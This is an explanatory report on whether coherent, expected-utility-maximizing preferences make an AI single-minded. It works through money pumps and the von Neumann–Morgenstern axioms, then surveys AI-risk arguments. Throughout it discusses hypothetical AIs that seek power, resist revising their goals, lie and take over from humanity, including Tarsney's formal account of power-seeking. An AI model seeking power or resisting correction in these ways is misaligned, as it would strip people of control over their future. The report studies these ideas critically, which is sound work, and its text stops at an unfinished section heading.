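# Does coherence make an AI single-minded?

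## What do "coherent" and "single-minded" mean?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences should guide its choices. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on them, usually a person but sometimes a company or a computer program. The field's best-known result dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences are consistent in a certain sense behaves as if it were maximizing a single number. Economists have used the result ever since, and some researchers who worry about advanced AI began using it in the late 2000s.

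They reason roughly as follows. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. A very capable AI would not let that happen, so its preferences will be consistent, and it will behave like a maximizer. A powerful enough maximizer then sounds like a machine that uses the whole world for one project. Several words in this argument, especially "coherent", have technical meanings quite different from their everyday ones. In this report, an agent is coherent if one expected utility function can represent its preferences.

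### Preferences and the money pump

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. To be indifferent between them is to find them equally good. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Each preference is unremarkable by itself, but together they form a cycle, with no favorite among the three. No one could give the toppings scores that match these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion.

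The cycle costs the eater money once a trader notices it. Suppose the eater has a slice of mushroom pizza and the trader charges one cent per swap. The eater prefers pineapple to mushroom, so they pay a cent to swap. They prefer onion to pineapple, so they pay another cent. They also prefer mushroom to onion, so they pay a third cent to get the mushroom slice back. The eater wanted every swap, but now has the original slice and three cents less. The trader can repeat the cycle, and after a hundred rounds the eater has lost three dollars.

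Decision theorists call this a money pump. The pizza version comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where the first swap costs a cent and the other two are free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a charge for every swap, as above. In its example, a newly hired professor with cyclic preferences over three job contracts pays the dean $20 per exchange and ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

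The story depends on three small assumptions. First, the eater must care enough about toppings to pay a cent. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will always accept some price, perhaps a tiny one. Second, the eater must want the cent. Yudkowsky answers doubts about this by saying the cent can stand for the time spent shuffling slices, which the eater could have used for something else. Third, the eater must consider each offer without looking ahead to later ones. Gustafsson grants that this simplest pump fails against an agent who sees the whole series of offers in advance, and builds more elaborate pumps meant to work against that agent too.

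Decision theorists say that the eater followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available option, keeping the slice and the money, was better in one respect the eater cares about and worse in none. Breaking the loop at any point fixes the problem. There are six ways to rank three toppings from best to worst (thirteen, if ties count), and every one of them is safe from this pump, whether it puts mushroom first or last.

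### Utility, with one gamble worked through

Once the loop is gone, we can represent the ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to preferred toppings. A rule that assigns such numbers is a utility function. If every option is a guaranteed outcome, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 100, 2, 1.

Gambles need more than an order. Suppose the eater now ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last, and faces a choice between a slice of pineapple and a closed box. The box holds onion with some probability and mushroom otherwise. If the box is nearly certain to hold onion, the eater takes it; if it is nearly certain to hold mushroom, the eater keeps the pineapple. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which the eater doesn't mind either way. Say it is three in four. Give mushroom a utility of 0 and onion a utility of 1. The box is then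 worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75,

and since the eater finds pineapple exactly as good as the box, pineapple gets 0.75 too. That weighted average, each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and the results added up, is the expected utility of the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) runs the same procedure, with the same figures, on holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

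These numbers also predict the eater's other choices. A box with an equal chance of holding onion or mushroom is worth 0.5, so the eater turns it down for pineapple, which is worth 0.75. A second eater could rank the toppings in the same order but find pineapple only slightly better than mushroom, worth 0.25, and would take the box. Only choices involving gambles reveal this difference in how strongly the two eaters prefer one topping to another.

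The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had put mushroom at 1 and onion at 5, pineapple would have come out at 4 and the coin-toss box at 3, and the first eater would still have kept the pineapple. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and degrees of different sizes. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much utility an agent has in absolute terms, and we can't compare one agent's 0.75 with another's without further assumptions.

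Jeremy Bentham and other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly use it as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. The preference need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that a person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or would rather die than let their child die, and that expected utility theory allows both.

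### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The pizza calculation took for granted that the eater values a gamble at its average. Why would anyone do that? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was to set averages aside and look for conditions on the preferences themselves. Their conditions, or axioms, apply to gambles, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome, and a gamble can have other gambles as prizes. There are four axioms:

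- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third gamble C.

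The pizza cycle violated transitivity. Continuity let us find the three-in-four box. It also implies that no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. That sounds worse than it is. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, even though they deny that they would risk their life for $10 at any odds. Independence means that an eater who prefers pineapple to mushroom also prefers "pineapple on heads, onion on tails" to "mushroom on heads, onion on tails", because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads.

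The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them, in the following sense. For any gambles A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when

Σ *p*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) · *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*<sub>B</sub>(*o*) · *u*(*o*),

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes and *p*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of *o* under A. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: *au* + *b* will do as well as *u*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function will do. The proof is old and secure. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a version that a computer has checked line by line.

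Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves no trader or exploiter. Arbital's page *Coherence theorems* defines such theorems as results on which an agent's beliefs or behavior must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else the agent suffers a penalty. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains no penalty, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Money pumps are separate arguments, offered as reasons to expect an agent to satisfy the theorem's axioms, and they rest on their own assumptions about what the agent knows and how it plans.

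The coherence axioms don't specify any particular outcome. Li's proof starts from any non-empty, finite set of outcomes. Its example is a car, some cash and a vacation, but the proof works just as well with paperclips, poems and living people. The axioms constrain how an agent's attitude to one gamble fits with its attitude to another, and leave open what the agent values most and how much less it values everything else. A coherent agent could, for example, care a little about human welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Yudkowsky, who expects sufficiently advanced AI to look coherent to us, also says plainly that coherence leaves open which things to value and how much.

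### Four things "single-minded" can mean

In discussions of AI, "single-minded" refers to at least four properties, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

"Single-minded" can mean that an agent values only one thing, and everything else matters to it only as a means to that thing. We can think of a utility function as a sum of terms, such as one for paperclips and one for human welfare, each with a weight that sets how much it counts against the others. The utility function of an agent with one goal has only one term.

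"Single-minded" can mean putting nearly all resources to one use. This describes what an agent does, which can look very different from what it values. A donor who cares about ten causes might send the whole budget to the one where a dollar does the most good. A health ministry whose only goal is more years of healthy life will still spread its money over vaccines, clean water and surgery.

"Single-minded" can also mean having goals that never change. This is different from having only one goal, because a person can keep the same dozen commitments for life, or have one obsession at a time and replace it every year.

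Finally, it can mean that an agent cares only about how the world ends up and gives no weight to how it got there, for instance to whether anybody lied along the way. Philosophers usually call such an agent "consequentialist".

The paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a dangerous AI, has all four properties, which may be why people so often treat them as one. In LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the imagined machine has one simple goal, converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and refuses to revise its goal because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Its goal covers only the number of paperclips, not how they are made. Critics also group the properties together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects to the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow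 goal" that they pursue in a consequentialist way.

Having one utility function is not the same as being single-minded in any of the four senses. In Yudkowsky's example, a shopper values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple, and always trades at those rates. The shopper's utility function is the number of apples, plus twice the number of oranges, plus half the number of plums. This one function covers three goods, so the shopper does not have one goal. Whether the shopper ends up with only one kind of fruit depends on prices, and on whether the tenth orange is worth as much to the shopper as the first. The theorem concerns preferences at one time, so a shopper who starts to value plums much more tomorrow can satisfy the axioms on both days.

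In the theory, the description of an outcome can include how it came about. An orange bought honestly and a stolen orange can be different outcomes with different utilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives lying as an example of a feature that can count in every possible outcome of an act. The theory can easily accommodate a strong aversion to killing, but absolute prohibitions are harder to fit in. An agent that refuses even the smallest risk of killing an innocent person, whatever else is at stake, violates the continuity axiom.

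An agent that "maximizes a utility function" also need not consult that function. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who saves as many lives as his budget allows. From outside, Robert's spending looks as though he had put a price of $500,000 on a life, but he may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repellent. A later theorem by Leonard Savage derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but adds that a match may be the best explanation of the preferences.

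### The inference

With the terms in place, the reasoning from money pumps to a single-minded machine comes to this:

1. Capable agents avoid exploitation.
2. So capable agents are coherent.
3. So capable agents maximize a utility function.
4. So capable agents pursue one goal at the expense of everything else.

The first three steps of the argument have appeared in print, though it is unclear whether anyone holds the argument in exactly this form. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a recent version. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for each trade around the cycle and ends up poorer, so over time competition may favor agents that are well modeled as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way. Thornley sets out much the same steps in order to criticize them. He objects to the move from 1 to 2 because he doubts that the threat of exploitation forces an agent's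 preferences to be complete. The move from 2 to 3 holds as long as "maximize" means only that the agent chooses as if it were maximizing, which is all the theorem supports.

Step 4, the one at issue, is a claim about the content of an agent's preferences, while steps 1 to 3 concern how those preferences fit together. None of the four axioms specifies that content. The research group AI Impacts treats whether agents will become coherent and how coherent agents behave as separate questions, and a person can answer yes to the first with very little evidence about the second. Step 4 can also mean more than one thing. "Pursue one goal at the expense of everything else" could describe an agent with a single term in its utility function, or an agent with many terms that devotes nearly all its resources to the same thing. The second agent might still set something aside for people, while the first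 would do so only if people were useful to it.

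## Do arguments for AI risk assume an AI with a single goal?

A coherent agent can have any number of goals, so no theorem supports the last step of the argument. People who warn about AI may still have relied on that step, knowingly or not. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks many of them have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting disaster, thinks the number of goals makes no difference to the danger.

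### What the early writers claimed about goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals could still do harm. He thought almost any advanced system would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from tampering, avoid destruction and gather resources, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. He called these tendencies drives. His opening example is a chess-playing robot, which has one goal, but the reasoning works just as well with several. A robot that wanted to win at chess, compose music and keep its owner company would also do better with more computing power, and could do none of these things while switched off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, in the plural, and to express them as a utility function.

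The AI in the paperclip example does have a single goal, by design. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by Bostrom, describes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom offered it as something that could exist, to show that an extremely intelligent mind can want something pointless. He later wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That is a reason to expect simple goals, but it is based on ease of engineering rather than coherence. It is also harder to apply to current models, which developers train on huge amounts of human writing.

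Yudkowsky rejects the inference from coherence to a single goal in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where we might expect to find it because he argues from money pumps to utility functions. He writes that logic can't prove that all apples have the same utility, because an agent is free to prefer particular apples to others.

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against reducing value to one thing. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he considers a pill that would give a scientist the joy of discovery without any discovery. He wouldn't take it, because he values the discovery as well as the joy. In *Fake Utility Functions*, from the same year, he criticizes people who think they have found the one simple principle that would make a superintelligence safe. Both posts show that he saw no conflict between having a utility function and valuing many things, though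 they are about what is worth wanting, not how many goals he expects an AI to have.

Later statements of the argument are similar. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs the case that coherence leads to worrying behavior. Her first premise begins "Whatever things you care about". By a goal-directed AI she means one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and there can be many such outcomes.

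### Amodei's charge

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei describes the pessimistic case before criticizing it. Developers train a model to do many tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to want power for itself, or to approach each new task in a way that leads it to seek power. It then seeks power in the real world, at humanity's expense.

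Amodei thinks this view mistakes a vague conceptual argument for a proof. In his view, one of the argument's most important hidden assumptions is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal in a consequentialist way. He reports that real models are far more psychologically complicated.

In Amodei's account, though, the pessimistic argument begins with a wide variety of goals, and power matters because it is useful for all of them. The argument would work equally well for a model with forty goals. It works only if the model's interest in power outweighs everything else the model has learned, including any scruples about methods. This requirement is closer to the second half of Amodei's charge, about consequentialism. He points out that developers can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve, so the model need not derive its methods purely from its goals.

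Yudkowsky had already answered the first half in a text that was circulating by March 2025, ten months before Amodei's essay. He explained that he and others had talked about a superintelligence with one goal because the mechanics are easier to describe. Such an AI compares actions by the expected number of paperclips. An AI with more goals might compare actions by the expected sum of twice the number of paperclips, three times the number of staples, a thousand times the number of giant mechanical clocks, and so on through a hundred terms. If none of the terms concerns people, people are no better off with the second AI than with the first.

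Yudkowsky says the argument for AI risk requires only that the AI not want anything like "galaxies full of fun-having sentient beings who care about each other". He adds that such an AI is monomaniacal only in the sense that humans are. People want many things, but they don't want to sort dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, so a creature that cared only about those heaps would think we were obsessed with human concerns.

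He has expressed the same view elsewhere. When someone asked how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence was to spend most of its resources on tiny, simple objects, he guessed about one in four, but said he had never considered the question before. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't start from an AI with one goal, but other writers do conclude that an AI would have something like one. In a 2026 forum discussion of Amodei's essay, a commenter defended Amodei's description by arguing that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, and cares only about results, will look for the molecule that takes the fewest resources to make and counts as a paperclip, a staple, or both. If its utility function has a hundred simple terms that level off at different rates, it will devote nearly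 all of the universe to the one that levels off most slowly, and so act as though it valued only that one. The commenter thought Amodei's main error was to call this a hidden assumption, when its proponents had argued for it openly as a conclusion. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the shape of the terms, which coherence does not determine.

Some people have explicitly treated coherence as if it implied a single goal. One reply to Amodei says in parentheses that, for a sufficiently advanced AI, one narrow goal and a set of complex goals become the same thing. Another writer expects a full superintelligence to have "ironed out a bunch of the wrinkles" and to be oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behavior. Neither remark comes with a reason. If the wrinkles are inconsistencies, removing them would give the AI one utility function, but that function could have as many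 terms as before. The eater had to rank all three pizza toppings to break the cycle, but could still care about each of them.

Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer the second half of the charge. An AI with a hundred goals might also be unwilling to lie or seize power for any of them, and we couldn't tell that by counting its goals. The word "monomaniacal" is also confusing, because another critic of Yudkowsky uses it for an AI whose values never vary with context. That critic agrees that the number of goals is irrelevant but still rejects the prediction of disaster.

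### A hundred chances to care about people

Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter if we already know that none of them concerns people. But we don't know this in advance, and an AI with a hundred goals seems more likely to have a good one than an AI with a single goal. He replies that each goal is so unlikely to be good that having a hundred of them doesn't help.

We can check this with a short calculation. Suppose that each goal has the same probability *p* of being the right kind, and that the goals are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. With *n* goals, the probability that all of them miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability that at least one is right is

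1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that a given goal is right | With 1 goal | With 100 goals | With 1 million goals | With 1 billion goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | nearly certain | nearly certain |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | nearly certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

If *p* is 1%, 69 goals are enough for an even chance that at least one is the right kind, so the number of goals matters a great deal. If *p* is one in a trillion, having a hundred goals instead of one makes the chance about a hundred times higher, but it is still negligible. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on *p* being extremely small. The monkey example illustrates what follows if *p* is that small, but doesn't show that it is.

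AI models learn from human writing, which should make them more likely to care about what humans care about. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow researcher, accept that human data helps, but not by much, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare it to asking the monkeys for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting each typo to the nearest real word, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them astronomically bad. The comparison shows that a tiny chance can improve hugely and still be tiny, but not that the chance for AI was anywhere near as small to begin with.

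Independence matters as much as *p*. All of an AI's goals come out of the same training, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the training method gives each goal a 5% chance of being right, and a four-in-five chance that it never produces a right goal. Averaged over the two cases, each goal still has a 1% chance. But an AI with a hundred goals has about a 20% chance of including a right one, compared with 63% if the goals were independent. Adding more goals barely helps, because the chance can't rise above one in five.

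The calculation also assumes that one right goal is enough. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but it illustrates how much one missing value could matter. If a good future needs ten things, and an AI has an independent 63% chance of valuing each, it has about a 1% chance of valuing all ten.

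Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a way around this problem, which is to give an AI a goal that refers to whatever people are trying to achieve. Nobody would then have to give it each human value separately, and the goal would need only one term in the utility function. They think current methods are too crude to instill such a goal reliably. The best-known argument for expecting slight kindness from AI is about a goal of roughly this type.

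### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made that argument to Soares in a 2023 exchange. By kindness he meant using some of one's resources to help existing weak agents get what they want. He was interested in tiny amounts of kindness, enough to make life good for a weaker species when this takes almost no resources. He thought humans are at least that kind, and guessed that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of existing weak creatures, even though it kills many of them when it has something to gain.

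Christiano thought varied preferences made a slightly kind AI more likely. If an agent's preferences have a trillion parts, only one of them has to be kind for the agent to be one-trillionth kind, and there are more chances of this when the parts are less correlated. Kindness on that scale would use so few resources that competition would hardly select against it. AI models also learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and do well in training by treating people kindly. Christiano accepted that other considerations might lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but he wrote that "~0% seems like a joke".

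One might suspect Christiano of singling out kindness because humans happen to be kind, and of assuming it is common for the same reason, as people might wrongly assume that aliens would enjoy human art. Christiano replied that the question doesn't depend on what humans happen to be like, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it.

Soares agreed that people alive today might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would find the right way. An AI might grant every wish within a budget, in which case only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. He also questioned whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He suspected that humans wouldn't satisfy another species'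 preferences in the right way either. If we met a young alien species, he thought, we would probably teach it about friendship and not simply give it what it asked for.

He also pointed out that an agent won't spend even a trillionth of its resources on people if it can spend that trillionth on something similar that it likes more. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he noted that horses are still around, although most have lost their economic use, because some humans enjoy having them. People would be safe from an AI that enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy any puppets it could make from their atoms, but a slight fondness for people might not be enough.

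Christiano thought this made helping sound stranger than it is. If people dislike how you are trying to help them, you try something else, and you don't need a theory of their deepest wishes to avoid killing them. After the exchange, Soares gave a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, and put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more. He hadn't tried to put a number on his overall confidence, and wasn't sure it would exceed 90%.

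In the later supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with billions of preferences. One of them is for "free people getting what they want", and it is strong enough for the AI to devote a billionth of the universe to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might also want to spare animals from being eaten alive by parasites, so if they had the power, they would change nature as well as preserve it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

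This kind of independence differs from the one in the calculation, which was about whether having one goal makes another more likely. The worry here is that satisfying one goal changes what the agent wants done about another. Writing a utility function as a sum of separate terms can make this easy to miss, because it suggests that the agent could pursue human welfare in one part of the universe and paperclips in another. The axioms don't require that form. For example, a coherent AI might value people only if they also looked a certain way.

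Most of the supplement's examples seem possible, but it is hard to say how probable they are. Yudkowsky and Soares call them illustrations, not predictions. Several of them leave people alive. In one, the AI builds a small habitable world and fulfills its inhabitants' cruel wishes along with their kind ones. In another, it holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. These examples give more support to the claim that people would lose control of their future than to the claim that they would all die. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even a happy reserve for humans a tragedy, because the rest of the universe would go to waste.

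Christiano and Soares were arguing about what an AI would do after taking over. Christiano did not claim that kindness would prevent a takeover. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought a takeover would be irreversible and probably a mistake even if it killed fewer people.

### Power-seeking without a single goal

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an AI might try to take over even if it has many goals, or goals nobody knows, because some things are useful for almost any goal. This is the usual argument, and philosophers call the idea instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a formal version.

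Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He treats this as the standard assumption in the field, though he is skeptical of the argument that the threat of exploitation forces agents to satisfy it. He notes that the assumption places no limit on what the agent wants. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. He favors no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of utilities, but gives zero probability to all outcomes being equally good, because such an agent would have no goals. The agent may value one outcome or many.

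He then defines power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose that one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and juice. If the agent likes juice best, it goes to the second café. The draw favors no drink, so, leaving ties aside, this happens a third of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases the cafés are equally good, and the agent picks one at random. The probability that it chooses the second is

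⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔.

Tarsney proves that, in general, a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the extra options widen the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the wider range, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Money and computing power might have this effect, because they improve the agent's chances at whatever it attempts. Under simplifying assumptions, survival fits too, since an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

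But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney shows that no ranking of every possible position by power can reliably predict which position a random agent will choose. He illustrates this with an example that has four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to ½, leaving the others at ⅙ each.

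Which position gives the agent more power depends on how many outcomes it likes. Suppose each outcome it likes has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. If it likes every outcome but one, the first position is worth 1 to it and the second ⅚, so it takes the first. If it likes just one outcome, the first position is worth ⅓ and the second ½, so it takes the second. An agent that cares about a single outcome therefore wants the kind of power that makes that outcome more likely, while an easily pleased agent wants the kind that protects it against the few outcomes it dislikes.

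These differences matter less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that almost any expected utility maximizer would want to seek such power, unless it expects to do very well without it or to lose too much by trying. The argument supports far weaker predictions about a world with many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for so much power.

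Tarsney leaves other questions open. An agent might dislike seeking power, or refuse to do it. If we know nothing about its preferences, it seems as likely to be averse to power as attracted to it, but developers don't choose an AI's preferences at random. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

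An argument that AI will be catastrophic for people needs more than this. It could be built from four claims:

- The AI would get much more of what it wants if it had much more power.
- It has a realistic chance of gaining that power at a cost it would accept.
- Any concern it has for people, and any scruples about its methods, are too weak or of the wrong kind to protect them.
- Its developers fail to discover and correct this in time.

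None of these claims is about how many goals the AI has, and the coherence theorems don't establish any of them. The third claim is the one that could fail if the AI cared a little about people. For the argument to succeed, someone has to show that the AI lacks this concern, that its other preferences would outweigh it, or that the concern would take a harmful form.

Amodei takes the danger seriously without assuming that an AI has a single goal. AI models pick up many strange behaviors in training, he writes, and some of these will be focused, persistent and destructive. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. Or it might believe it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. When Amodei calls such behavior coherent, he means that the model can stick with a plan over a long task, which it could do even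 if its preferences violated the axioms. He thinks something like this could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but rejects the view that general principles make one inevitable, or even probable.

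## Can a coherent agent care a little about human welfare?

The simplest AI that cares slightly about people has a utility function with two terms,

*U* = *P* + *wH*,

where *P* is the number of paperclips in an outcome, *H* is a measure of human welfare, and *w* is the weight on human welfare, a small positive number. Let *H* be the number of people living good lives, and let *w* be 0.001. One more person living well is then worth a thousandth of a paperclip to this AI, so it will give up a paperclip only if more than a thousand people benefit. That is a very slight concern, and we can test whether it is a coherent one.

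### Checking the four axioms

Consider three ways the world could turn out.

| Outcome | Paperclips | People living well | *U* if *w* = 0.001 | *U* if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 4 million | 8 billion | 12 million | 4 million |
| Factory world | 10 million | none | 10 million | 10 million |
| Idle world | 5 million | none | 5 million | 5 million |

With a weight of 0.001, the AI ranks the shared world first, the factory world second and the idle world last. It assigns each gamble a single number, the gamble's expected utility. Its preferences are complete because, for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. They are also transitive, because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers.

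Continuity requires some mixture of the shared and idle worlds to be exactly as good as the factory world. As the chance of the shared world rises from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture climbs smoothly from 5 million to 12 million, so it must pass through 10 million. It does so at a chance of five in seven. In general, if the AI ranks B between A and C, the right chance of A is

(*U*(B) − *U*(C)) / (*U*(A) − *U*(C)).

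To check independence, suppose we replace the shared world with a coin toss between it and the idle world, and do the same to the factory world. The two gambles are worth 8.5 million and 7.5 million, so the gap has shrunk from 2 million to 1 million, but the same option is still ahead. In general, if we mix any two gambles with a third, so that each keeps a probability *q*, we multiply the gap between them by *q*. Because *q* is positive, this can't change which is larger.

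None of these steps depends on the size of *w* or the meaning of *H*. The axioms couldn't single out a small weight anyway, because its size depends on our units. If we count people in thousands, the same AI has a weight of 1. The arithmetic would also be the same if *H* were the number of staples or the number of people in pain.

The checks also work when *w* is 0. The AI then ranks the factory world first, the idle world second and the shared world last, and finds the idle world as good as a gamble with a one-in-six chance of the factory world and a five-in-six chance of the shared world. The checks work when *w* is negative too, so an AI that would give up paperclips to make people worse off can also be coherent. Coherence therefore gives an AI no reason to adopt or drop a small concern for people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of expected utility theory in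 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, objecting that it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

A small concern for human welfare also doesn't leave the AI open to a money pump. The AI pays for a trade only if the trade raises its expected utility, so a series of trades can't leave it with less expected utility than it started with. Gustafsson argues that looking ahead protects a coherent agent even from an endless series of offers, which some critics have suggested could trap it. Whether such a small concern would ever change what the AI does depends on its options.

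### A concern that only breaks ties

One kind of slight concern does fail the test. For example, an AI might always prefer the gamble with more expected paperclips, and consider human welfare only when two gambles offer exactly the same expected number. It would rather people lived well than not, so in a sense it cares about them. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

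No positive weight on human welfare describes this AI. It wouldn't give up a paperclip for any number of people, but any positive weight implies that it would for enough of them. With a weight of 0.001, 1,001 people would be enough, and with a weight of one in a trillion, slightly over a trillion would be. A weight of zero doesn't describe it either, because the AI would then be indifferent between outcomes with the same number of paperclips, however people fared in them.

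If we watched the AI choose only between guaranteed outcomes, we might not be able to tell whether it gives each person a tiny weight or considers people only to break ties. Assume there can never be more than 8 billion people, and paperclips come in whole numbers. If the AI values each person at a trillionth of a paperclip, all 8 billion together are worth less than a hundredth of a paperclip to it, so it makes the same choices as the tie-breaker. Gambles would show the difference, because the AI with the tiny weight would give up a small enough chance of a paperclip to help people, and the tie-breaker would not.

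This is also how the tie-breaker violates continuity. Let A be a world with one paperclip and no people, B a world with no paperclips and 8 billion people living well, and C a world with neither. The AI prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a mixture with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of A has more expected paperclips than B, so the AI prefers it. If the chance of A is zero, the mixture is just C, which is worse than B. The AI satisfies the other three axioms.

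Violating continuity exposes the AI to trades it will almost certainly lose from. Suppose a trader offers it a one-in-a-trillion chance of a paperclip if a thousand people stop living well. The AI accepts, and would still accept if the chance were a trillion times smaller. Gustafsson describes a trade of this kind and calls the argument based on it "almost a money-pump argument". The trader nearly always gets something for nothing, but occasionally has to hand over a paperclip, so the AI's loss isn't certain.

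Gustafsson needs an extra principle to show that the trade is irrational, namely that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return. He thinks this principle is compelling, though perhaps less plausible than the rule against certain losses. One could object that an agent that values A infinitely more than C makes no mistake by paying. He replies that such an agent would pay any finite price for any increase in the chance of A, however small, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a note that an infinite difference in value might justify fanaticism. In another note, he gives an example of preferences that violate only continuity and can't be exploited for a certain loss. Continuity therefore has the weakest support of the four axioms on his own account.

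An AI could therefore care about human welfare only as a tie-breaker with little risk of being exploited. If it wanted to satisfy continuity, it could either give human welfare a small positive weight or stop caring about it, and both changes would satisfy the axiom equally well.

Continuity also rules out infinitely strong concerns, such as an absolute refusal to risk killing anyone. An AI that put human survival ahead of any number of paperclips would violate it. To satisfy continuity, the AI would have to accept some risk to humanity, perhaps an extremely small one, in exchange for enough paperclips.

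### Harsanyi's theorem

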